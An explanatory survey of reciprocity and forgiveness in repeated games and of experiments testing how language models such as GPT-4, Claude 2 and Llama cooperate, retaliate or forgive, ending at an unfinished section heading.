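# Reciprocity, unforgiving defection and the cultural evolution of cooperation among language-model agents

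## The games, the strategies and the measures of forgiveness

Reciprocity means treating others according to how they have behaved, such as by returning a favour or refusing one to somebody who refuses favours. Biologists and economists use it to explain why people and animals cooperate even when each could gain in the short term by taking advantage of the rest. Since 2023, researchers have looked for reciprocity in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a game in a prompt, ask the model for a move, add the other player's move to the prompt and ask again. Some models stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal, while others resumed. In longer experiments, where new agents learn from their most successful predecessors, some populations grew more generous over time and others less.

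Nearly all of this work takes its games, strategies and statistics from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Before anyone tested a language model, game theorists had found that a threat never to forgive deters betrayal better than milder threats do, but leads to large losses once somebody defects by mistake.

### A known end and an open end

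In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 with computer tournaments between strategies, and several of the language-model experiments reuse his payoffs. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

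Even in one-shot games, people cooperate about 37% of the time on average, according to meta-analyses cited by Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a defection now may bring a loss later. How much it changes depends on whether the players know which round is the last. Suppose they know there are ten rounds. In round ten, a defection can't bring a later loss, so each player does best to defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and nothing they do in that round will alter it, so each defects there too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it predicts defection in all ten rounds.

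The argument requires each player to be rational and to expect the other to reason in the same way at every step. A player who thinks the other might return favours can do better by cooperating for a while and defecting near the end, and economists have shown that such reputation-building can be an equilibrium. Human subjects appear to play in a similar way. According to Affonso's summary of the experiments, their cooperation declines as the end approaches and typically settles between 10 and 20% in the final round. A known end therefore makes forgiveness harder to study, because a player who defects in round eight may be responding to an old betrayal or only to the approaching end.

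In a game with no fixed end, another round follows each one with probability δ, so the average game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds. A payoff two rounds away counts for δ² of its face value, because the game may stop before the players reach it. Whether a player does better by cooperating then depends on how the other player responds to defection.

Take first an opponent who plays grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. Steady cooperation against this opponent earns

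3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiply both by (1 − δ), and cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now replace the opponent with one who plays tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's previous move. Defecting for good is no more attractive here than it was against grim trigger, since both opponents answer it with defection for good. The tempting plan is to defect once and make up. The defector takes 5, cooperates in the next round while the opponent retaliates, earns 0 there, and is back at 3 a round from then on. Over the two rounds that differ, the plan earns 5 where cooperation would have earned 3 + 3δ. Cooperation is at least as good when

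δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 0.67.

When δ is between 0.5 and 0.67, grim trigger deters defection but tit-for-tat does not. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation earns 7.5 points, defecting against grim trigger earns 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns about 7.8. Grim trigger works in shorter games because a defector cannot restore cooperation by accepting one bad round.

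Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ended their open-ended games with probability 0.05 after each round, so δ was 0.95 and either threat was enough to sustain cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. At 75%, δ is 0.25, which is below both thresholds, so defection is weak evidence about a model's willingness to forgive.

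A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at every value of δ, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The folk theorems show more generally that, when players are patient enough, almost any average payoff between mutual defection and the best the game allows can arise in some equilibrium. Predicting which strategies should be common therefore requires a further assumption, and much of the literature assumes that players sometimes make mistakes.

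### What mistakes cost

Suppose two players both use grim trigger, and each mistakenly does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes in 5% of rounds. A round passes without error with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the first error comes after 1/0.0975 rounds on average, or about ten. Cooperation then ends for good, even though neither player intended to defect, because the strategy gives them no way to restore it. The chance that cooperation survives fifty rounds is about 0.6%. Language models draw their answers partly at random, so an accidental defection between two of them is plausible.

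Tit-for-tat does better than this, but by less than its reputation suggests. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then copies that defection, and the two take turns punishing each other until another error breaks the pattern. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs this. The player always answers cooperation with cooperation and usually, but not always, answers defection with defection. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's version, the player lets a defection pass with probability 10%. One of the two players is due to retaliate in every round of the feud, so the feud lasts about ten rounds on average. Deterrence weakens slightly because a one-time defector now loses 3 points in the following round only nine times out of ten. The minimum δ at which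 cooperation is worthwhile therefore rises from 0.67 to 2/2.7, or 0.74.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If one of two players using this strategy defects by accident, that player earns 5 and keeps defecting, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the error. The strategy is weak against a player who always defects, because it returns to cooperation every second round. The defector alternately earns 5 and 1, an average of 3, which equals the reward for mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, the defector earns more than a cooperator would for every δ below 1, so with these payoffs win-stay lose-shift does not deter constant defection.

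In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) measured the trade-off between recovering from errors and resisting exploitation. Their players take turns. A cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, and 5% of moves go wrong. They considered all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. One of these, called Forgiver, answers a defection with a single defection, then cooperates again whatever the other player does. The table gives total payoffs over 100 moves by each player; two players who cooperated without error would earn 200 each.

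| Strategy | Against a copy of itself | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Grim trigger | 28.1 | 9.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 | 5.1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 106.5 | −35.0 |
| Forgiver | 174.8 | −36.1 |
| Always cooperate | 190.0 | −80.0 |

Wherever the score in the first column rises from one row to the next, the score in the second falls. Grim trigger's score is close to what the ten-round estimate implies, with about 20 points coming from the rounds before the first error and most of the rest from accidental cooperation afterwards. Win-stay lose-shift scores poorly against itself because the players take turns, and it corrects errors only when they move simultaneously.

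Zagorsky and colleagues then had the strategies compete under the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Of 10,000 random starting mixtures, 77% ended in a stable alliance in which Forgiver made up 82.6% of the population, 18% ended with everyone playing grim trigger, and 5% ended with everyone defecting. The outcome depends heavily on how much a cooperative move gives the other player. When it gave 2 instead of 3, 52% of the mixtures ended in grim trigger and 33% in the Forgiver alliance. When it gave 5, 93% ended in the alliance.

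Forgiver and grim trigger each keep the other out when common. A lone Forgiver among grim-trigger players earns −12.7, while they earn 28.1 from one another. A lone grim-trigger player among Forgivers earns 152.0, while the Forgivers earn 174.8 from one another. These payoffs imply that, with only these two strategies present, Forgiver would have to start with about 64% of the population to win. Its much better record in the full contest depends on the mix of other strategies.

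Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove a more general result, that no unforgiving strategy is robust. They call a strategy unforgiving if there is some history of play after which it defects for ever, whatever happens next. Grim trigger and always defect are both examples. A strategy is robust if there is some fixed share of invaders that it can always drive out, however many rival strategies the invaders use between them, provided that players are patient enough and errors are rare enough.

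The proof for grim trigger uses a rival strategy that plays exactly like grim trigger, except that it starts afresh if both players happen to defect in the first round. The two strategies differ only after that double accident. When two rivals meet, they then earn a long run of 3s. A grim-trigger player who meets the rival earns 5 once and 1 in each later round. The rival, in turn, earns 0 instead of 1 in the round when it tries to cooperate, and then defects too. As players become more patient, the long run of 3s outweighs that one lost point by a larger factor, so a smaller group of rivals is enough to displace grim trigger. Grim trigger's inefficiency after a double defection therefore makes it vulnerable, even though players hardly ever reach that part of the game.

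This theorem applies to infinitely repeated games, in the limit as patience approaches perfection and errors approach zero. It implies nothing about a ten-round match between two chatbots, and the figures for Forgiver show that grim trigger can be quite hard to displace at an error rate of 5% over 100 moves. Forgiving is also not enough by itself. Dal Bó and Pujals show that win-stay lose-shift passes their test if twice the reward for mutual cooperation exceeds the sum of the two payoffs that a persistent defector collects from it. With Axelrod's payoffs (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1), both sides equal 6, so the condition fails. A variant that punishes for longer before returning to cooperation passes for any payoffs if the punishment is long enough. The proof requires nR > T + (n − 1)P, where n sets the length of the punishment. For Axelrod's payoffs, n = 3 is enough, because 9 exceeds 7.

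Human play is not a forgiving standard either. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) note in *Nicer Than Humans* that people commonly favour simple strategies such as always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so a language model that plays grim trigger is doing what many people do. Dal Bó and Pujals acknowledge that experiments on repeated games have found little support for win-stay lose-shift.

### Strangers and reputations

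All of these strategies rely on direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. They don't work between people who meet only once. Indirect reciprocity can work in that case because you treat a partner according to how that partner has treated others, but you need some way to find out what the partner did.

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. In each round, the players form new random pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor may give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or may do nothing. If everybody donates, each player gains b − c for each time they give and receive, but a player who only receives gains more. Two donation decisions in opposite directions make up a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs b, b − c, 0 and −c in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the donor game, however, the person you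 help is not the person who will help you.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built their experiment on this game and set out the theory behind it. The simplest account of reputation is the image score, which rises when a player donates and falls when a player refuses. A donor who uses image scoring helps only recipients whose score is above some threshold. This keeps out plain free riders if qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. A donor gives up c now, and the good score this earns brings a later donation worth b only if the next donor knows about it, so its expected value is qb. In a game that doubles every donation, b is twice c, so donors must know the score more than half the time.

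Players who help everyone can undermine image scoring. If a population contains both these indiscriminate helpers and players who use image scores, the two groups behave identically and earn the same as long as nobody refuses to donate, so the indiscriminate helpers can become more numerous by chance. Once they are common, a player who never donates meets few refusals and prospers. Game theorists call the indiscriminate helpers second-order free riders because they leave punishment to others. Image scoring also discourages punishment, because a donor who refuses to help a known defector loses standing just as the defector did.

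Later models fix this by taking the recipient's reputation into account when judging a donor's action. If reputations can only be "good" or "bad", eight norms can keep cooperation stable, and all eight include a rule called justified punishment: a good donor must refuse to help a bad recipient, and stays good by doing so. Helping everybody is no longer a harmless variation, because helping a bad recipient breaks the rule. These norms require players to know more than image scoring does. To judge whether Anna was right to refuse Ben, an onlooker must know what Ben had done, and perhaps to whom. Cooperation also still depends on the ratio of benefit to cost and on the chance of knowing another player's reputation, which is why Vallinder and Hughes stress population size, the density of social networks and customs around gossip. Studies from 2025 and 2026 derive equilibrium conditions for donor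 games in which the players themselves spread the gossip.

Backward induction also applies to the donor game, since a donor in the last round has no reputation left to protect. Vallinder and Hughes block it by not telling the agents how many rounds there will be. They also don't give the agents a continuation probability δ, as some open-ended games do, so any horizon the agents assume is a guess.

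### Cultural evolution

The replicator equation treats strategies as fixed objects that become more or less common. In cultural evolution, strategies can also change as they pass from one individual to another. This process needs three conditions, which Vallinder and Hughes take from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ in their ideas and behaviour (variation), others must be able to pick up those ideas through teaching, imitation or language (transmission), and some ideas must spread more readily than others (selection), perhaps because they are useful or because successful people hold them.

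Genes meet the same three conditions, but culture meets them more loosely. A cultural trait can survive much rewording, whereas genetic copying has to be almost exact. People can also learn from anyone, not just their parents, and they often deliberately improve the ideas they adopt, while genetic mutation is undirected.

Vallinder and Hughes argue that language models in commercial use will meet all three conditions for cultural evolution, because models and prompts differ, text passes from one agent to another, and users keep the agents that serve them well. Their experiment divides this process into generations. In each generation, a population plays the game once in full, and then new agents replace the low scorers. (A "model generation" is a release of a model family, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5.) The new agents read the survivors' written strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and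 Hughes acknowledge that the experiment replaces agents all at once between generations, while real replacements are spread over time.

Some experiments with selection don't involve transmission in this sense. Payne and Alloui-Cros also remove poor performers and multiply good ones, but a successful agent's successor is another copy of the same model with the same prompt. Such a tournament can show which dispositions succeed among which other agents, but it cannot show a norm forming, because no agent learns from an earlier one.

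### The forgiveness rate

The most common statistic in this literature is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. It describes a pairing more than a player. Over ten rounds, for example, a tit-for-tat player cooperates ten times with a partner who always cooperates and once with one who always defects.

A finer description gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For the classic strategies, leaving errors aside, these are:

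| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (10%) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most studies of language models report coarser measures. Affonso uses reciprocation, the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and forgiveness, the probability of cooperating after the opponent defected. The forgivingness score of Singh and colleagues is essentially the same as Affonso's forgiveness, since it is the share of the opponent's defections that the player meets with cooperation in the next round. Forgiveness in this sense averages over the table's second and fourth columns, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which have a zero in both, each score zero.

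A ten-round match makes the consequence plain. Let the opponent cooperate three times, defect in round four and cooperate from then on.

| Player | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 | Cooperation rate | Forgiveness rate | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C C C D C C C C C C | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C D C C C C C | 9 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 8 of 8 |
| Grim trigger | C C C C D D D D D D | 4 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 8 |

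The tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation in round six and the grim-trigger player never does, yet both have a forgiveness rate of zero. The rate measures only how a player responds immediately after the other defects, and both respond by defecting. They differ in how they respond after a round in which they defected and the other player cooperated, which is shown in the third column of the earlier table. A forgiveness rate near zero is therefore consistent with grim trigger, as Affonso says, but it is equally consistent with tit-for-tat, which game theorists usually present as the forgiving strategy.

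Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can be told apart only if the opponent returns to cooperation after defecting. If the opponent in the example had kept defecting after round four, both strategies would have produced the same ten moves, and no statistic could have distinguished them. Their moves are also identical throughout a match against any of four standard test opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Affonso uses all four, though the design also includes other fixed opponents and matches between models, in which a defector may return to cooperation.

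The rate misleads in other ways. A player who tosses a coin every round will "forgive" about half of all defections without responding to them, so its forgiveness rate is meaningful only alongside its rate of reciprocation, which is also about half. Win-stay lose-shift scores zero in the example above, but against an opponent who defects in all ten rounds it cooperates after four of the first nine defections. The rate is undefined when neither player ever defects, because there are no defections to forgive.

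Fontana and colleagues supply part of the missing information, because their measure of forgiveness also counts penalties. A player incurs a penalty in each round in which it keeps defecting after an opponent who had defected has gone back to cooperating. In the example, grim trigger incurs a penalty in every round from the sixth on, and tit-for-tat incurs none. The penalty count would distinguish the two strategies if it were reported separately, but it is harder to interpret when combined with the player's immediate responses to defection in a single score.

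The most direct test is to have a model play against the opponent in the example. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, using an agent that defects once and then always cooperates. This test doesn't establish why a player keeps defecting. The player may be unforgiving, or may have noticed that this opponent never retaliates and can be exploited. In the ten rounds above, grim trigger earns 39 points and tit-for-tat 29. If the number of rounds is known, the approaching end is a further reason to defect. A second match, against an opponent that never defects, helps distinguish these motives, because a player who defects only to punish betrayal has no reason to defect there, while one who exploits cooperative opponents does.

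## GPT-4's permanent defection after one betrayal, 2023

Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and their colleagues in Munich and Tübingen released the preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* in May 2023. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After an opponent defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the opponent always cooperated from then on, and the researchers called the model unforgiving. A revised version with two more models and an experiment on people appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025.

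### The set-up

The prisoner's dilemma was one of 144 two-by-two games that Akata and colleagues had the models play. Each player can rank a game's four outcomes in 24 ways without ties, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the two rows or the two columns only renames the options, so each distinct game appears four times among those pairs. Akata and colleagues sorted the 144 games into six families, one of which contains the prisoner's dilemma and its close relatives. Every model played every model, including itself, for ten rounds of each game.

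The prompt explained the rules in plain sentences and gave the total number of rounds. It named the options F and J because a word such as "cooperate" could itself influence the answer. The record of earlier rounds gave both players' choices and points. The model replied with one token (the unit in which a language model produces text), here a single letter. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to 0, so the model always gave the more probable letter.

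In the journal version, GPT-4 scores highest of the five models in all six families, with 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family. The score is a player's points divided by what that player would have earned if both sides had always acted to its advantage. A high score doesn't show that a player cooperated, because with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs below, a player who exploits a constant cooperator scores 1, while two players who cooperate throughout score 0.8 each.

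### Ten rounds against a partner who defects once

For a closer look at the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used these payoffs, with GPT-4's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **GPT-4 defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In round one GPT-4 cooperated and the partner defected, so GPT-4 earned 0 points and the partner 10. In round two GPT-4 defected while the partner returned to cooperating, which reversed the scores. The partner could first retaliate in round three but cooperated again, so from round four on the prompt contained evidence that GPT-4 could defect without punishment. GPT-4 kept defecting through round ten and finished with 90 points to the partner's 10.

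Permanent defection earned GPT-4 more points in this match than forgiving its partner would have, but it gave the pair the lowest combined score of the three strategies compared here, at 100. Tit-for-tat would have earned each player 74 points, for a total of 148. If GPT-4 had cooperated throughout despite the betrayal, it would have earned 72 points and its partner 82, for a total of 154.

The models also played against two simpler scripted opponents. The table gives the journal version's count of the rounds, out of ten, in which each model defected.

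| Model | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against the defect-once agent | Points from the defect-once agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 74 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 played similarly against the partner that defected once, but Claude 2 defected just as readily against a partner that never defected, while GPT-4 did not defect against that partner at all. GPT-3.5 cooperated again with the partner that had betrayed it and defected against the one that hadn't. GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 cooperated whatever happened, so their moves are not evidence that they forgave a betrayal, and may not even be evidence of a preference for cooperating. The researchers left several smaller open models out of the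 main experiments because those models picked the first option listed more than 95% of the time, whichever it was.

GPT-4's moves in all three matches fit grim trigger. Tit-for-tat does not fit, because it would have returned to cooperation in round three against the defect-once agent. Win-stay lose-shift would have produced the same moves as GPT-4 in that match, but against a constant defector it would have defected in only five of the ten rounds, while GPT-4 defected in nine.

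Permanent defection after one betrayal does not fit everything GPT-4 did. Against Claude 2, GPT-4 defected in seven rounds and earned 43 points. With these payoffs, that total is possible only if seven rounds were mutual defection (35 points), one was mutual cooperation (8), and in the other two GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected (0). By the second of those two rounds, Claude 2 had already betrayed GPT-4, so a grim-trigger player would have defected. The match with GPT-3.5 is closer to this pattern, since GPT-4 defected in eight rounds and GPT-3.5 cooperated in seven of them.

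### What changed GPT-4's answer

The researchers then altered the prompt to see whether the result depended on its wording. They shuffled the order of the options, replaced F and J with other pairs of letters, and counted the winnings in dollars or coins instead of points. For the journal version, they added two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games, and payoffs described in words. They concluded that no particular feature of the prompt explained why GPT-4 kept defecting after one betrayal.

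The paper's own figures support a weaker claim. GPT-4 and the defect-once agent both cooperated in at most one round of ten under every combination of letters and units except two, both of which used coins. Calling the units coins instead of points doesn't change the incentives, but with certain letters it coincided with a different response to the same betrayal.

Akata and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 kept defecting because it had failed to recognize that its partner would cooperate again. They told it beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. This earned it 95 points, five more than before, because both players now defected in the first round, whereas previously only the partner had. So GPT-4 defected even when it had been told what its partner would do.

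The most informative change was a prompt telling GPT-4 that the other player can make mistakes. The researchers took the idea from an experiment by the economists Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in which people forgave more readily when they knew that moves could go wrong. The journal version reports that GPT-4 started cooperating again after its partner's defection when given this prompt. If it defected only in round two and cooperated after that, as tit-for-tat would, it earned 74 points, 16 fewer than without the added information, and its partner earned 64 more.

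### Grudge or exploitation

GPT-4 may have kept defecting because its partner defected in round one, as the word "unforgiving" suggests, but equilibrium play in a game with a known end would also explain the defections. So would exploitation, at least from round four, when the earlier rounds showed that the partner did not retaliate and that defection earned 10 a round, compared with 8 for cooperation.

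Equilibrium play does not explain GPT-4's behaviour in the experiments by Akata and colleagues, although they note that continual defection is the equilibrium policy here. A player who reasons backward from round ten defects in round one as well, but GPT-4 opened with cooperation and cooperated for all ten rounds with the constant cooperator, GPT-3, Llama 2 and a copy of itself. Even a player who can't complete the full induction should see that defecting in the last round is safe. In further experiments for the journal, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. They suggest that it may lack the means for backward induction and long-term planning.

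Exploitation is harder to rule out. GPT-4 always cooperated with the constant cooperator, so it was not exploiting every opponent from the start. But because it never defected in that match, it had no evidence that defection would go unpunished. It got that evidence when it retaliated against the defect-once agent. Its continued defection after that could have been either retaliation or exploitation, since both would produce the same moves.

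The prompt variants help a little in telling the three explanations apart, because the explanations predict different moves in them. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Match | Equilibrium play | Grudge | Exploitation once the partner seems harmless | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | D throughout | C throughout | C throughout, if it never tests the partner | C throughout |
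| Defect-once agent | D throughout | C, then D | C, then D | C, then D |
| Same agent, GPT-4 told of the single defection | D throughout | C until the betrayal | D throughout | D throughout |
| Same agent, GPT-4 told of possible mistakes | D throughout | C, D, then perhaps C | C, then D | C again after the betrayal |

None of the explanations fits every row. The third row counts against a plain grudge, since GPT-4 defected before the partner had done anything, though a player might retaliate in advance against a betrayal it expects. The fourth row counts against plain exploitation. Information about mistakes did not make the partner more likely to retaliate, and defection still earned 2 points more in every round, so a player interested only in points had no reason to stop. A player with a grudge did have a reason, because an accident is easier to excuse than a betrayal.

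The mistakes prompt therefore shows that a small addition to the text was enough to return GPT-4 to cooperation with this partner. It doesn't show that GPT-4 inferred, as a person might, that the defection could have been an accident. In ordinary writing, a remark that people make mistakes is usually a plea for leniency, and a model trained on such writing may respond to the plea without inferring anything about the partner's intentions. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same prompt in a match against a constant defector, since mistakes can't plausibly explain ten defections in a row. They could also have used a partner that defected once and then played tit-for-tat. Against that partner, further defection would soon earn 5 points a round instead of 10, so a player who only wanted points would have a reason to return to cooperation well before the end.

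One-token answers also make the defection harder to interpret, because the model gives no reasons for its choice. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports a case where GPT-4 did give reasons. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma presented as a matter between friends, it wrote that a single meeting left no chance to learn or adjust, and gave this as its reason for cooperating. A theorist would expect the lack of a future to favour defection. Written reasons may not be the cause of a choice, but in the repeated game they would have shown whether GPT-4 mentioned the first-round betrayal or the easy points.

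In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) object that earlier experiments record how particular games turned out without revealing the strategies that produced them. To find those strategies, they described one previous round to a model, asked for its next move, and repeated this 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, followed the grim trigger strategy, cooperating every time after mutual cooperation and defecting every time after any other outcome.

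GPT-4o also defected after an outcome in which it had defected and its partner had cooperated. The prompt for that case mentioned no betrayal by the partner, so a grudge can explain the answer only if the model assumed an earlier offence. Exploitation, or simple persistence in defecting, is therefore a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o. The result is weaker evidence about the GPT-4 of 2023, a different model that had cooperated with every partner until the partner defected.

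### How many observations there are

At temperature 0, GPT-4 gives its most probable answer and its partner follows a script, so a hundred runs of the same match would provide hardly more information than one. The ten rounds aren't independent observations either, because once GPT-4 has defected in round two, every later prompt includes that defection and the 10 points it earned. The main result is best counted as a single observation for each wording of the prompt.

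The changes of letters and units matter more than the length of the games because they supply nearly all the independent variation. Three pairs of letters and three units give nine combinations, and two of these produced a different result. Permanent defection was GPT-4's usual response to this description of the game, but nine prompts that share most of their text are too few and too similar to show how often it would respond this way to other descriptions.

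The statistical tests appear to overstate the amount of evidence. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 outscored the other players in the prisoner's dilemma, using a t-test with about 153 degrees of freedom, which requires at least that many data points. But the eight players (five models and three scripts) form only 64 ordered pairings, and the reported rates and scores are consistent with one game per pairing. The test seems to have counted each round as a separate data point, although rounds within a game depend on each other.

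Temperature 0 also hides how close a decision was. If GPT-4 gave the letter for defection a probability of 51%, it defected every time, just as it would have at 99%. A near tie would explain why coins could change the outcome when points and dollars did not, but the choices alone can't confirm it. Repeated sampling above temperature 0 can reveal such ties. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make answers relatively predictable, and still found that Meta's Llama 3.3 cooperated after a betrayal in 13 of 50 calls.

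### The Battle of the Sexes and the experiment with people

GPT-4's persistence didn't reduce its score in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did in the Battle of the Sexes. In this coordination game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the one who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything. People often settle on taking turns.

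The researchers paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so their choices matched in only five. It earned 50 points, whereas taking turns would have earned it 85. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither an equilibrium argument nor self-interest can justify this behaviour. GPT-4's permanent defection may therefore have been partly a habit of repeating its own earlier choice, rather than a grudge or a calculation.

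GPT-4 had recognized that its partner was alternating. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round five, or from round three when they presented the game as one between two strangers. They then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before each choice of its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to take turns in round five, and the two players met in eight of the ten rounds.

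The journal version tested the method on human partners. The researchers recruited 195 people through Prolific, an online platform, and had each play ten rounds of both games, in random order, for a bonus that depended on their points. They told participants that the opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4, either in its basic form or with the prompt to predict first.

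In the Battle of the Sexes, participants who faced the predicting version earned about 0.74 points more per round (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two sides chose the same option more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt made no detectable difference to participants' scores (0.10 points, interval −0.31 to 0.51). The Bayes factor of 0.2 means that the data were about five times as likely if the prompt had no effect as if it had one. Rounds in which both sides cooperated became slightly more common (β = 0.24, interval 0.05 to 0.42). Participants were also more inclined to believe that the predicting version was human, but the article's figures for this must contain a misprint, because the estimate of 0.54 lies outside its interval of 0.05 to 0.42.

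None of this tests forgiveness directly. The researchers used only the prediction prompt with people, not the one about mistakes, and no participant followed a script of betraying GPT-4 once and then cooperating. Joint cooperation depends on both players, so the small increase could mean that GPT-4 forgave people more often or that people defected less.

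## Retaliation against opponents of varying hostility, 2024

A test with one betrayal can show that a model retaliates, but not how much defection it will tolerate first. In 2024, Fontana and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and others nearly always. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shifted from lasting retaliation to steady cooperation when the opponent cooperated in more than about 60% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent cooperated every time. Newer models have since replaced these models from 2023 and 2024.

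### One hundred rounds against a random opponent

The opponent cooperated with a fixed probability α in every round, whatever the model did. Fontana and colleagues raised α in steps from 0 (a constant defector) to 1 (a constant cooperator). Each game lasted 100 rounds, and each model played 100 games at each value of α. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 so that the 100 games could differ, whereas *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* used a temperature of 0.

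The prompt included Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the number of rounds (100), and an instruction to aim for as many points as possible in the long run. It used "Cooperate" and "Defect" as the names of the options instead of neutral letters.

A player who wants only points should defect in every round of this game. Defection earns 5α + (1 − α) = 1 + 4α on average and cooperation earns 3α. The opponent never reacts, so no later loss offsets the difference of 1 + α. This difference grows as the opponent becomes friendlier. At α = 0.9, defection earns 4.6 points a round and cooperation earns 2.7. Because the opponent never reacts, the experiment can't show whether a model would make peace with a partner who would reward it for doing so, or whether its retaliation would deter anyone.

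### The memory window and the comprehension questions

The models saw only the ten most recent rounds. Fontana and colleagues chose this window after testing Llama 2 against a constant defector. With the whole history in the prompt, Llama 2 began defecting steadily within five to ten rounds, but gradually returned to cooperating, and did so fully after round 50. With a ten-round window, it kept defecting. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 favours positive words and has trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. The window made no difference to Llama 3, which kept defecting, or to GPT-3.5, which kept cooperating in about a fifth of rounds.

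Fontana and colleagues considered defection the only logical response to a constant defector, and they kept a memory window that produced it. Llama 2's retaliation against the most hostile opponents is therefore partly a product of the set-up. With the full record of play, the same model would have looked endlessly forgiving, and a ten-round experiment would have ended before the drift began.

They also checked whether the models understood the prompt, which earlier studies had mostly taken for granted. In three 100-round games against an opponent that chose each move by coin toss, they asked the models questions at every round about the rules (such as the payoff for a given pair of moves), the history (such as what a player did in round five) and the current state (such as a player's total points). The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100% of the time. Llama 2 had done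 much worse on the totals when it had to add them up itself, so the final prompt supplied them. These checks make it less likely that a model defected because it had misread the payoffs, but they don't show whether it used the information in its answers when it chose a move.

### How strategy frequency estimation works

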